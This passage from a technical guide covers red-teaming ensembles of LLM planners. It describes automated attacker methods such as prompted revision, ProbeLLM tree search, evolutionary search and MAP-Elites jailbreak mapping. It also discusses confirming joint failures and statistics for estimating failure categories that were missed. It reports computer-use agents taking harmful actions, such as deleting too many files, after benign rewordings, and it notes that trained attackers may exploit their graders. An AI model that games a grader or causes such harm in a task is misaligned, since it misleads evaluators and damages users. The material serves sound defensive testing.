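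The competition that Kurakin and colleagues describe shows the same gap. Teams wrote attacks without access to the defences they would face. The attack with the highest average success rate won, fooling the defences 78.2% of the time, but it fooled its hardest defence only 13.6% of the time. The runner-up averaged 77.7% and fooled its hardest defence 34.1% of the time, so it looks more promising for a search that needs every model to fail.

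Recent evidence from language models is limited. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports that prompts found to make Llama 3.1 8B fail also work on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The test used only 15 prompts, and both models come from the same family. The judges also marked 90–97% of all responses as failures, so it is hard to tell whether they could recognise a good response.

Attacking only one proposer is most likely to miss tasks that are moderately hard for all of them. In the example with three proposers, an attacker that tests only the first would find failure probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and develop the wrong task, while testing only the third would give 0.1 and 0.5 and lead it to the right one. This is a good reason to attack the most reliable proposer, since it has fewer failures and a larger share of them must be joint. But that proposer may be the weakest on a particular kind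 of task, so testers should repeat the search with a different starting proposer for each kind.

A compromise is to search against two or three dissimilar proposers, then check whether the rest fail too. Kurakin and colleagues explain that an image fooling several models is more likely to fool another. The winning team built its attack against eight models, averaging their outputs with nearly equal weights, which may partly explain its weak result against the hardest defence.

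The attacker should usually count any failed plan as a success, rather than require a particular mistake. In the competition's other attack track, teams had to make classifiers give a specified wrong label. The best attack succeeded only 40% of the time on average, and every attack failed completely against at least one defence. Planners that all forget the same step may be easier to steer towards a shared mistake than image classifiers, but requiring that mistake from the start makes the reward even sparser.

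Testers can run a small trial to choose between searching against one proposer and searching against all of them jointly. They collect about 50 varied failures from the most reliable proposer and run those tasks on the rest of the ensemble. If several tasks make every proposer fail, the single-proposer search is worth continuing. If none does, the near misses show which proposers succeeded, and a joint search can start from the tasks that came closest to making those proposers fail.

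## Running an automated attacker, confirming its finds and retesting after repair

Once testers have a grader and a scoring objective, a program can do most of the searching. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red-teaming for generative models, treats automated red-teaming as a search problem with three parts: the prompts an attacker may use, the goal, and the operation that turns earlier prompts into new ones. Automated attackers differ mainly in that operation.

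### The search loop

Against an ensemble, one round of the search has five steps:

1. The attacker writes a task and a reference plan that solves it.
2. An automatic check rejects the task if it is unrealistic or impossible.
3. Each proposer writes several plans.
4. The grader marks every plan, and the objective turns the marks into one score.
5. The attacker receives the score, usually with the grader's reasons, and uses them to write the next task.

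In the pharmacy example, the first version of the task might open by stating that the old database mixes micrograms and milligrams. All five proposers include a conversion, so the score is close to zero. In the second version, the attacker moves this fact into a long table of field descriptions, and two proposers miss it. In the third, only the sample records show the mixed units, and all five proposers miss them. The task remains valid because a proposer could still discover the problem by planning to inspect the records.

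The published attackers described next scored one model at a time, so testers would have to give them a joint score instead.

### Attackers that revise from feedback

The simplest attacker is an ordinary language model whose prompt contains its earlier attempts and their results. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one called AutoElicit on computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' instructions had to stay realistic and harmless, as they would in a search for failed plans. But the study excluded ordinary mistakes and counted only unsafe actions that an agent worked towards after misreading the request.

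AutoElicit turned 66 ordinary computer tasks into 361 starting points, each pairing a slightly reworded instruction with a harm it might cause. This stage cost a few hundred dollars. The attacker then revised each instruction up to ten times, and judge models checked every revision before the agent ran it. If the run caused no harm, an analysis of the agent's actions was added to the attacker's history. Without the judges' check, both the success rate and the quality of the instructions fell.

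Against Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search produced a harmful action from 72.5% of the starting points that involved the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. Most successes (69–86%, depending on the setting) needed at least one revision. Jones and colleagues had kept only original tasks that caused no harm in five runs, so the rewording probably caused the harmful actions.

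A prompted attacker tends to keep refining one idea. The 437 successful instructions against Haiku fell into only 29 broad groups. One recurring pattern was a vague request to clean up files, which led agents to delete too much. Jones and colleagues got more varied starting points by asking the model for a diverse set in one request instead of asking for each separately.

### Tree search in ProbeLLM

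Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a more systematic attacker. ProbeLLM stores its questions in a tree, with each question attached to the one it grew from, and begins with benchmark questions that the target model answered wrongly. It then repeats four steps:

1. It chooses between two kinds of search. *Macro* search looks for new topics by showing the attacker a representative sample of earlier questions and asking for something different. *Micro* search makes small changes to one existing question, such as replacing a name.
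2. It moves down the tree to a promising question.
3. The attacker writes a new question from it, using web search or Python code to establish the correct answer.
4. The target answers, a judge model marks the answer, and ProbeLLM updates its counts for every question along the path.

The same rule governs the choice of search and the choice of question. Each option gets a score of

E/N + c × √(ln M / N)

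where N is the number of tests that have grown out of the option, E is how many of those the target failed, M is the number of tests under the option's parent, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose c is 1 and M is 20. A question with 5 failures in 10 tests scores 0.5 + 0.55, or 1.05. A question with no failures in 2 tests scores 1.22, so ProbeLLM tries it next, since two tests are weak evidence against it. If two more tests also produce no failures, its score drops to 0.88 and the search returns to the first question.

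Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on twelve models, with 100 tests for each of five benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, the targets failed between 31% and 90% of the new questions. With GPT-5.2 as the attacker and the small model Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the failure rate was 71–90%. Two earlier methods produced lower failure rates, AutoDetect at 38–67% and PAIR at 35–46%. PAIR keeps refining a prompt until it works. Its final success rate was about 90–99%, but it produced many unsuccessful questions before reaching the successful ones.

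The failures ProbeLLM found were also less scattered. Its grouping program left 37% of Llama's failures ungrouped, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR.

Each ProbeLLM test cost less than 10 cents on average, so 500 tests cost less than $50. Long plans would cost far more to write and grade. Huang and colleagues restricted ProbeLLM to questions with definite answers and left open-ended tasks for future work.

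In a human review, about 94% of the questions had correct reference answers. Errors in the other 6% matter little when the target fails most questions anyway, but in a search for joint failures they could outnumber the real ones.

Testers could adapt ProbeLLM to an ensemble by replacing E/N with the average joint score of the tasks generated from each option, though nobody appears to have tried this.

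### Training and evolving an attacker

*Reinforcement learning* changes the attacker's weights to make it more likely to write tasks like those that scored highly. A trained attacker can then write promising tasks with little compute, but the training needs many graded plans. Training also tends to reduce the variety of tasks. If hiding a unit mismatch works every time, the attacker will tend to repeat it unless the score rewards novelty. Jones and colleagues considered this approach difficult for computer-use agents because each run is expensive and an attacker might learn to exploit the judge, and both problems also apply to plans.

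*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of tasks, discards the weakest, and changes or combines the strongest, without changing the attacker's weights. Variations on one successful task can take over the population, so many searches use an archive to preserve variety. The changes also have to make sense. *Where World Models Break* (2026) reports a search for inputs that defeat *world models*, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. Swapping a component for another of the same type helped most when the components had distinct meanings, while in simpler cases standard search could do as well. In a planning task, such a swap would replace one unit with another or one deadline with another, instead of changing words at random.

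The table gives a rough comparison. No published study appears to test all four attackers on planning tasks. The last two rows are based more on how the methods work than on measurements.

| Attacker | Main cost | Variety | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | New plans for every revision | Depends on the starting tasks | Keeps polishing one idea |
| Tree search | New plans for every branch | Higher, if it sets tests aside for new topics | Follows a branch that scored well by luck |
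| Reinforcement learning | Many graded plans before it becomes useful | Low without a reward for novelty | Repeats one trick or exploits the grader |
| Evolutionary search | Plans for a whole population in every generation | Often falls over time | Variations on one task take over |

Lin and colleagues similarly complain that automated search in general scales well but often lacks diversity. More tests don't necessarily help. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a search that scored 25,691 rewordings of 241 multiple-choice questions. It was good at picking out individual rewordings that caused wrong answers, but revealed no new kind of wording that did so reliably. Lin and colleagues suggest combining automated search with human ideas. People can point a search towards a promising strategy, and may get ideas for new strategies from what it finds.

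### When the attacker overlooks the same things

An attacker that overlooks units can't deliberately hide a unit mismatch. It might still create one by chance, and the score would then guide it to similar tasks. But the attacker often writes the reference plan too. If that plan also lacks a unit check, a grader that relies on it will pass all five bad plans, and the attacker will abandon the task as too easy. An independent source for the reference plan and grading rules may therefore matter even more than an independent attacker.

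The models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, for example, usually made the same mistake, so an attacker from that group could easily write that mistake into its own answer key.

ProbeLLM hints that attackers find fewer kinds of failure in models like themselves. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each found ten groups of failures when attacking GPT-5.2, while another set of runs against it found only five. Huang and colleagues don't name the attacker in those runs, but they usually used GPT-5.2. A generally weak attacker is unlikely to explain the low count, because the same runs found 16 groups in a small Mistral model, compared with 13 and 14 for the Claude and Llama attackers. If GPT-5.2 was attacking itself, it found half as many groups as the other two attackers did. However, these are single runs, and the number of groups depends partly on how the program sorts the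 failures.

The AutoElicit results suggest the opposite. Claude 4.5 Haiku elicited harmful behaviour from itself at 70.6% of the operating-system starting points, compared with 72.5% for GPT-5. For tasks with several applications, the figures were 58.2% for Haiku and 60.8% for GPT-5. However, a third model, o4-mini, had already proposed the possible harms, so Haiku didn't have to identify its own weaknesses from scratch.

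Including an attacker from another model family is sensible, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and evaluate against the same tests. Testers can check directly by showing each candidate attacker several plans that people have identified as flawed and seeing which flaws it recognises.

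### Rule-based generators and human teams

A *rule-based generator* fills in templates. For example, it might choose two databases, create a mismatch in units, currencies or time zones, and place the only evidence of it in a random document. It can generate thousands of tasks with almost no compute. Because the program creates the trap, it can also record what a sound plan must contain. Its main limitation is that it covers only the mismatches its author listed.

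People with practical experience can supply traps that neither a template nor a model would include. The nearest precedent for a human-run joint search is probably *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 questions from subject experts. According to Scale AI, which helped create it, a question could go to human review only if several frontier models answered it incorrectly or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions, or roughly 19%, met this standard. Experts could therefore find shared failures fairly often in the models of the time, although many of the questions later proved faulty.

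What human and model attackers find depends on what testers ask them to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. They adapted five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each to the same attacker model, which used the same method each time. The attacker made 22,500 attempts, 20,812 of them usable, to obtain harmful responses from five models.

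Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm explicitly (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). The kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the choice of target model (1.31). Repeating the experiment with a frontier model as attacker gave the same main patterns.

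The results for examples and definitions are less certain than they look, because these features varied only between the five original sets, which also differed in other ways. Definitions may also have lowered success by triggering refusals, which are rare in ordinary planning tasks. Feffer and colleagues conclude more broadly that finding few problems in an area is evidence about the instructions as well as the model, and this should hold for plans too. For example, an attacker told to look for missing safety steps will mostly find those. Testers should therefore run several sets of instructions and publish them with the results.

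### The budget

Suppose testers try 10,000 tasks on five proposers and collect three plans per task from each, or 150,000 plans in total. If they instead test the most reliable proposer first and drop the 95% of tasks it handles, they need 30,000 plans from that proposer and 12 from the other four for each of the 500 remaining tasks, or 36,000 in total. At an assumed 50 cents to write and automatically grade each plan, the cost falls from $75,000 to $18,000.

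However, the testers lose the other four proposers' graded scores on 9,500 tasks. The attacker could therefore miss a task that defeats all four and needs only a small change to defeat the fifth.

Three plans are also a small sample. If the most reliable proposer fails on a task 20% of the time, there is a 51% chance that all three plans are sound and the testers wrongly drop the task. They can estimate how much they are missing by testing the other proposers on a random 5% of the dropped tasks. This adds 5,700 plans, for a total of 41,700.

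The saving shrinks as the attacker improves. Once 30% of its tasks defeat the first proposer, the same procedure needs 66,000 plans.

### Confirming a joint failure

The highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 tasks, and on each one there is a 10% chance that all five proposers fail in any given round. After three rounds per task, about 27 tasks will have had two joint failures, and one will probably have had three. That task will appear to fail every time, but its true joint failure rate is 10%, the same as the other 999.

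Testers should therefore set aside the plans that led them to select a task and draw new ones. Twenty new rounds on the task where failure seemed certain would produce about two joint failures, close to the true rate. Twenty rounds take 100 plans per task, so confirming 100 finds would add 10,000 plans.

*Where World Models Break* retests its finds on nearby inputs as well as with new random seeds. Both the selected inputs and their neighbours still caused larger errors than the comparison inputs. For the pharmacy task, testers could change the drug names and the number of wards. If the joint failure disappears when one drug is renamed, it is probably a quirk of that input. The study recommends recording the input, the search budget, the failure measure, the retest result and the results on nearby inputs.

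The next step is to have a second evaluator check the attacker's reported successes. Jones and colleagues had three researchers review a sample of AutoElicit's reported successes, and a majority of them accepted 79.5%. The difference was larger in a group of difficult cases where GPT-5 attacked Claude 4.5 Opus on operating-system tasks. The automatic evaluator reported success for 93.3% of starting points, but the human reviewers confirmed only 56.7%.

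Many errors in Humanity's Last Exam survived expert review. Its reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, yet *HLE-Verified* accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood. Another 1,143 needed corrections, and the remaining 689 could not be settled. On questions with a wrong problem statement or answer, correcting the error raised the models' accuracy by 30–40 percentage points on average. The exam had kept only questions that models failed, which favoured faulty questions, and a search for joint failure has the same bias.

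Automated checks can also raise false alarms. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that its automated auditors flagged too much, so an expert decided whether to repair, regenerate or remove each flagged item, and every repaired item went through all the checks again. Test tasks should be handled the same way, because fixing an ambiguous sentence can introduce a new error or remove the difficulty that caused the failure.

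Finally, testers can reduce each confirmed task to the smallest version that still defeats every proposer. Software engineers use a similar method, *delta debugging*, to isolate the part of an input that crashes a program. Testers remove part of the task, check that the reference plan still works, and collect new plans from the proposers. If all the proposers still fail, the testers leave that part out. Otherwise, they restore it and try removing another.

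In the pharmacy task, reduction might remove the downtime limit, the list of wards and the instructions for staff, leaving only a request to move doses in mixed units to a database that assumes milligrams. This shorter version makes the cause obvious and gives developers a clearer target for repair. At three plans per proposer, every attempted deletion requires 15 plans, so it makes sense to reduce only confirmed finds.

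It also helps to keep, alongside each failure, the most similar task that at least one proposer handles. ProbeLLM uses such pairs when it describes a group of failures, because typical failures alone don't show where the problem stops. For the pharmacy, that task might be the same request with an added sentence stating that the units differ.

### Repairing the ensemble

The easiest repair is to change the format of the task. The hospital could require every request to list the units both databases use. This would probably fix the original failure without retraining a model, but only if the person filling in the form knows the units. A form also can't anticipate every requirement. Jones and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every constraint a user expects an agent to respect. A faulty form would also mislead all five proposers at once.

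Another option is to replace one proposer. A single sound plan is enough to prevent joint failure, so one replacement with different weaknesses could help on many tasks. Jones and colleagues took 117 confirmed finds from two Claude models and ran each three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35–54% of the finds caused harm at least once, so each agent avoided harm in all three runs on roughly half to two thirds of them.

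Testers shouldn't judge a replacement proposer only on the tasks that the search found. The search selected those tasks because every current proposer failed on them, regardless of whether the replacement would, so a replacement no better than the old proposer will look better on them. It may also fail on other tasks where the old proposer provided the only sound plan. A fair comparison needs a random sample of ordinary tasks and a new search against the changed ensemble.

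The remaining option is to retrain the proposers. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of questions that ProbeLLM had made them fail and questions they had answered correctly. Accuracy on difficult questions improved most with about 150–200 training examples and declined slightly with more. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger training sets concentrated too heavily on a narrow range of failures. Performance on ordinary benchmark questions stayed stable. The difficult test questions also came from ProbeLLM, so these results don't show how the retrained models would do against a different attacker.

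### Whether shared retraining creates shared weaknesses

Retraining every proposer on the same finds could remove one joint failure and create another. Suppose all five pharmacy planners learn from the same examples to always convert micrograms to milligrams. If the new database already does this automatically, they may convert the doses again, and patients would receive a thousandth of the right dose.

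Shared retraining can still be worthwhile. If the original omission caused joint failures on 1% of tasks and the double conversion causes them on 0.1%, β has fallen by nine tenths. The danger is that the repair looks complete because every task on the old list now passes.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, because no published study appears to have retrained several planners on the same joint failures and then searched again. More capable models often make more similar errors, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also notes, so improving all five proposers in the same way might make their remaining errors more alike. But that evidence compares existing models and doesn't measure the effect of retraining.

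Sharing failures through prompts raises the same concern. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), five small models write machine-learning programs, and each receives the same log of all five models' recent crashes. This should prevent repeated mistakes, but if the models all draw the same wrong conclusion from the log, they may all make the same new mistake.

Alternatively, the examples could be divided among the proposers. With 100 confirmed finds and five proposers, each proposer could train on 40, with each find going to two proposers, so that no single example shapes all five. If the training works, the evaluator will have about two sound plans for similar tasks. That is enough if it judges each plan on its merits, but not if it follows the majority. The examples should be divided by cause of failure, because if one proposer sees the micrograms example and another sees a nearly identical one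 about grams, both still learn the same rule.

*Diversity training* addresses the problem more directly by penalising models for making the same errors. Researchers developed it mainly for classifiers and other small prediction models, and it is unclear how well it would work for language models that write plans. It also requires control over how the proposers are trained, which an organisation using models from several companies won't have.

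### Searching again after a repair

Before repair begins, testers should group the confirmed finds by cause and hide some whole groups from the developers. If they split the finds at random, near-copies of the same task would appear in both the hidden and visible sets, and a proposer that had memorised a visible task would probably pass its hidden copy.

Two hidden test sets are useful. One contains new examples of causes that the developers have seen, such as a unit mismatch in a laboratory instead of a pharmacy. Success on these shows that the repair extends beyond the original wording. The other contains causes that the developers haven't seen. A repair to unit handling wouldn't obviously help with these, but a drop in performance would suggest that it has damaged something else.

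The hidden finds all come from a search against the old ensemble, so testers need a new search to detect weaknesses that the repair created. They should rerun the original attacker with the same budget and instructions to compare the number of confirmed failures before and after the repair. They should also run an attacker that wasn't used in the first search, since developers may have repaired only the kinds of failure that the first attacker tends to find.

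If either search leads to a confirmed new joint failure, the developers make another repair and the testers search again. The testers also need a new hidden set whenever the developers have seen detailed enough results on the old one to tailor repairs to it.

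## Covering the known failure categories and estimating what was missed

Grouping confirmed failures by cause also shows how narrow a search has been. An attacker might return a hundred confirmed joint failures, ninety of them unit mismatches in different settings. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for single models, where a search that rewards only harmfulness can keep selecting one effective family of attacks. Testers can counter this by listing the known kinds of failure and directing the search at each. Statistical methods from ecology and software testing give a rough estimate of how many kinds remain undiscovered, though a directed search violates most of their assumptions.

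### Building the category list

A good list draws on hazard analysis, past incidents and earlier finds, because each of these misses things that the others catch.

Chemical engineers analyse hazards with a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP. For each part of a plant's design, a team uses fixed guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than", to identify possible deviations and asks what would happen if they occurred. Testers can do the same with each step of a reference plan. For the pharmacy step "load the doses into the new database", "no" could mean that records never arrive, "late" that a doctor changes a dose after the copy was made, and "more" that a dose arrives a thousand times too large. Each of these failures is a candidate category. The method works well for written steps, but if the reference plan leaves out a backup, the guide words won't lead testers to consider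 how a backup could fail.

Incident reports include failures that a team might never think of on its own. A hospital's records of dosing errors and near misses are an obvious place to start. However, they contain only the errors that somebody noticed, and people rather than AI systems wrote most of the plans that led to those errors.

Testers can group earlier joint failures by the correction that repairs the plans. Some failures won't fit any group, so the list needs an "unclassified" category. A person should read the failures in that category because new categories will appear there first.

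The list of failure categories will also need revising. When Microsoft's AI red team began in 2018, it focused on traditional security flaws and attacks on classifiers. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), its scope has since grown with the systems it tests, and the team now uses its own *ontology*, or structured description, of AI vulnerabilities.

### Counting failures by category and proposer

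Testers can then record results in a table like the one below, which uses invented numbers. Each row covers tasks designed to provoke one kind of failure. Columns A to E show how many of those tasks each proposer's plan failed on.

| Category | Tasks | A | B | C | D | E | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched units or formats | 60 | 24 | 21 | 27 | 20 | 23 | 17 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 60 | 25 | 22 | 26 | 19 | 24 | 0 |
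| Ambiguous limits | 60 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Errors in a shared manual | 60 | 41 | 6 | 38 | 44 | 40 | 4 |
| No way to reverse a change | 15 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Joint failures need their own column because they can't be calculated from the other columns. Mismatched units and steps in the wrong order have almost the same individual counts, and if the proposers failed independently, each row would average about 0.5 joint failures. But the units row has 17 and the ordering row has none. The table also shows that proposer B provides nearly all the protection against errors in the manual, so replacing B could be dangerous even if its overall failure rate is ordinary.

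The last row looks reassuring mainly because the search covered only 15 tasks of that kind. Even if they were a random sample, finding no joint failures would be consistent with a rate of up to 18%, by the formula used earlier to limit β.

Testing a minimum number of tasks in each category prevents such gaps. With 10,000 tasks and 30 categories, testers could reserve 100 tasks for each category and let the attacker use the other 7,000 wherever it scores best. Only valid tasks should count towards the minimum, since the attacker may have trouble writing tasks for a category and have most of its attempts rejected.

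*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related rule that requires an automated search to activate at least six threat categories. For joint failure, it is safer to require the attacker to search every category than to find a failure in each, because an ensemble may be sound in some categories and the attacker would then have a reason to submit doubtful finds.

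### Keeping the best task of each kind

*MAP-Elites* is a search method that keeps the best example of each kind instead of the best examples overall. Its archive is a grid with one task in each cell. MAP-Elites is a *quality-diversity* method, and according to *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming brought such methods to red-teaming.

For planning tasks, the rows of the grid could be 30 failure categories. The columns could describe where the decisive fact appears: in the request, in an attached table, only in sample records, or in none of the documents, so that a planner has to ask for it. This gives 120 cells. The search then works as follows:

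1. Testers place a few starting tasks in their cells. Most cells are empty.
2. The program picks an occupied cell at random, and the attacker changes the task stored there. It might move the sentence about units into a table, for example.
3. The proposers plan for the new task, the grader marks the plans, and the program calculates a score.
4. The program works out which cell the new task belongs in.
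5. If that cell is empty, the new task goes in. If the cell is occupied, the task with the higher score stays.
6. The program returns to the second step until the budget runs out.

A new task competes only with the task in its own cell, so a moderately successful task about deadlines can stay in the archive alongside much stronger tasks about units. It may also become the starting point for a strong task in a neighbouring cell.

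To make this a search for joint failure, testers can score each task by the product of the proposers' failure probabilities, so that each cell keeps the task most likely to make all the proposers fail.

With only a few plans per task, a poor task can get a lucky score, fill a cell, and block better tasks for the rest of the search. The program can reduce this risk by collecting new plans for the stored task each time a challenger appears, and comparing the challenger's score with the stored task's average over all its plans.

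Scores also become hard to compare if the developers change a proposer during the search. *DEI* (2026), which evolves small programs that fight one another, has a similar problem because the score that decides a program's place in its archive changes during the search. It therefore evaluates the programs separately against a fixed set of human-written opponents. Testers could similarly run every archived task on one fixed version of the ensemble at the end of the search.

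A grid requires someone to choose its boundaries in advance. The archive in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) requires only the number of cells. Each cell has a centre. If a new result is farther from every centre than the two closest centres are from each other, the archive gives it its own cell and removes one of those two centres. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* uses no grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text. That would be risky for plans, because a pharmacy task and a laboratory task can contain the same unit trap in very different words.

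### Comparing archives for several models

In February 2026, one research team used MAP-Elites to map which jailbreaks worked on different language models. A language model placed each prompt in a 25-by-25 grid according to two features, one of which was how strongly the prompt appealed to authority. Two judge models scored how far the response departed from the intended behaviour, and a cell counted as vulnerable if its score was above 0.5.

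The archive made the search much broader. With 15,000 queries to Llama 3 8B, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the cells, compared with 5% for prompts chosen at random. But a filled cell isn't necessarily vulnerable. The search filled 72% of the grid for GPT-5 Mini and found no vulnerable cells. The highest score was exactly 0.50, so a slightly lower cut-off would have changed the result.

The team also ran smaller searches, of 3,000 queries, against five other models from three developers. It reports that 296 cells were exploited in none of these models, 64 in one, 43 in two, 28 in three, 30 in four and 28 in all five. These counts cover only 489 of the grid's 625 cells and leave 136 unexplained, so any percentage calculated from them is doubtful.

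Even if the count of 28 is right, some of those cells may not be joint failures. Each model had its own search and archive, so a different prompt may have defeated each model in the same cell. To find out, the team could test each cell's five stored prompts on the other four models, which would take only 560 runs.

The overlap is also hard to compare with chance. On average, the searches found between 71 and 146 vulnerable cells per model. If these were scattered independently over the grid, all five models would be expected to share about 0.07 cells. But the searches seem to have explored similar areas, since any two archives had 48–69% of their combined cells in common. The smallest archive held about 116 cells on average. If all five searches had visited those same 116 cells and the models had failed independently within them, they would have shared about 19 vulnerable cells. Much of the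 overlap of 28 could therefore come from which cells the searches visited. Repeated runs also gave different maps. For Mistral Large 3, the number of vulnerable cells averaged 146, with a standard deviation of 77.

The 296 cells exploited in none are no more reliable as a guide. No search filled more than about 28% of the grid on average, so many of those cells may be untested.

### What a full grid leaves open

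If the pharmacy's testers fill all 120 of their cells, they will have tried at least one task of every kind they listed. But a cell can contain thousands of possible tasks, so a single task is weak evidence about it.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, distinguish cells that a search has visited, cells where it has found a real exploit, and cells where someone has bounded how severe the remaining failures can be after a repair. They argue that training on one example from a cell is not enough to call the cell repaired. They studied models that score reasoning steps, but the distinction applies equally to plans, and anyone reporting "95% coverage" should say which kind of cell they counted.

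They also show why even a high share of repaired cells can be misleading. In a simulation with 576 cells, they gave each cell a known severity from 0 to 1 and assumed a nearly perfect repair of every cell the search reached. As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the worst remaining severity stayed at 0.95. At 96% coverage it was still 0.62, although the average across all cells could be at most about 0.04. Coverage limits the average severity and the number of bad cells, but not the severity of the worst cell, which may be among those the search missed.

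A limit on the worst case requires information about distance. Suppose testers can measure how different any two tasks are, every possible task lies within distance r of one they have tested, and severity changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If no tested task has a severity above ε, then Shihab and Afrin's result is

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r

For plans, L is probably too large for this to help. Deleting the one sentence that says the old database mixes micrograms and milligrams hardly changes the text of the pharmacy task, but it could turn joint failure from rare to likely. Until someone finds a distance measure that puts two such versions of a task far apart, a full grid guarantees nothing about the tasks that fall between its examples.

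Switching to a worse grader can also leave the coverage figure almost unchanged. In one test, the jailbreak-mapping team replaced its broad judges with a classifier that recognised only openly toxic text. The search still filled 62% of the grid for Llama 3 8B, almost the same as before, but the number of vulnerable cells fell from 370 to 288.

### Estimating the chance of a new category

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they haven't seen. Rare species are the most informative, since a sample in which many species appear only once has probably missed others. *STADS* (2018) applies this idea to *fuzzing*, which runs software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes.

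Suppose testers have 200 confirmed joint failures in 30 categories, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice. The *Good–Turing* estimate of the chance that the next find belongs to a new category is the number of categories seen once, f₁, divided by the number of finds, n:

f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

The formula works because two quantities are almost equal for a rare category. If a category accounts for a share p of all finds, the chance that it appears exactly once in n finds is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that it is missing from the first n finds and then turns up in the next one is p × (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up over all categories gives the estimate without anyone knowing p. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 11% around the 6% estimate.

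A related formula by Good and Toulmin predicts how many new categories will appear if the search continues. If the sample grows by a fraction t, the first terms of the prediction are f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of categories seen once, twice and three times. Fifty more finds would increase the sample by a quarter, so testers should expect about 2.7 new categories. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the method performs well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable beyond that, because the powers of t grow quickly and the terms alternate in sign.

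These figures don't measure how often each category of failure occurs in everyday tasks, because they count only the failures an attacker found. A category that makes up 1% of those finds might account for none or half of the joint failures in a real hospital.

The counting also goes wrong when one test reveals several new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th test of a program enters a long stretch of code that no earlier test had reached. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, which raises the estimate to 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one element seen exactly once. There are three here, so the estimate is 3%. In experiments on eight programs, this method's median error was about a fifth of the original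 method's.

A joint failure can cause the same problem, because the five plans may fail for five different reasons. If find number 201 involved five new categories, the ordinary estimate would rise to 17/201, or 8.5%. Counting finds instead of categories would give 13/201, or 6.5%, if the earlier 12 categories came from 12 separate finds.

If a search has found no joint failures, there are no categories to count. Fuzzing often finds no bugs, so testers count new stretches of code instead. If every new bug would also involve some new behaviour, such as running new code, the chance of a new bug is at most the chance of new behaviour. Testers of planners could count combinations of a failure category and the set of proposers that failed, including near misses. A new kind of joint failure would always be a new combination, so the same reasoning should apply, although nobody appears to have tried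 it.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea from situations missing from a sample to those with too few examples to judge reliably. Testers of an ensemble could set a minimum of, say, 20 examples for each type of real request, then estimate what share of everyday use comes from types with fewer.

### Estimating the number of categories

A 6% chance of a new category doesn't reveal how many are missing. The 6% could belong to one category or to 6,000 categories that each make up one find in 100,000. For this reason, Anne Chao proposed an estimate of the *minimum* number. In its simplest form, it adds a term to the number of categories already seen:

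30 + f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 30 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 42

So at least 12 categories probably remain unfound. This result depends heavily on small counts. If only three categories had appeared twice, the estimated total would be 54. Estimates also vary by method, even on the same data. *Jackknife* methods, which are based on how the count would change if some finds were left out, give a total of about 42 in the first version and 48 in the second.

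Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, tested seven estimators of this kind on how many basic blocks, or short stretches of code, a fuzzer could reach in six widely used programs. After a day on the video program ffmpeg, the fuzzer had reached an average of 15,296 blocks, and the highest of the seven estimates of the total, Chao's, was 17,237. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had reached 22,555. Liyanage and colleagues call such estimates "false peaks".

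After a day of testing gif2png, a small image program, the fuzzer had reached 486 blocks. All seven methods estimated a total of 486, which suggested that none remained, but after a week the fuzzer had reached 506. Testers who stop when new failure categories stop appearing could likewise miss some.

Testers could also look at a graph and mistake slow growth in coverage for a plateau. Liyanage and colleagues examined week-long tests of 32 programs, and for 31 of them could find no level at which code coverage stopped growing. For most programs, each tenfold increase in testing time added about the same amount of newly covered code, so the curve soon looks flat on a linear time scale.

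### Comparing two teams' finds

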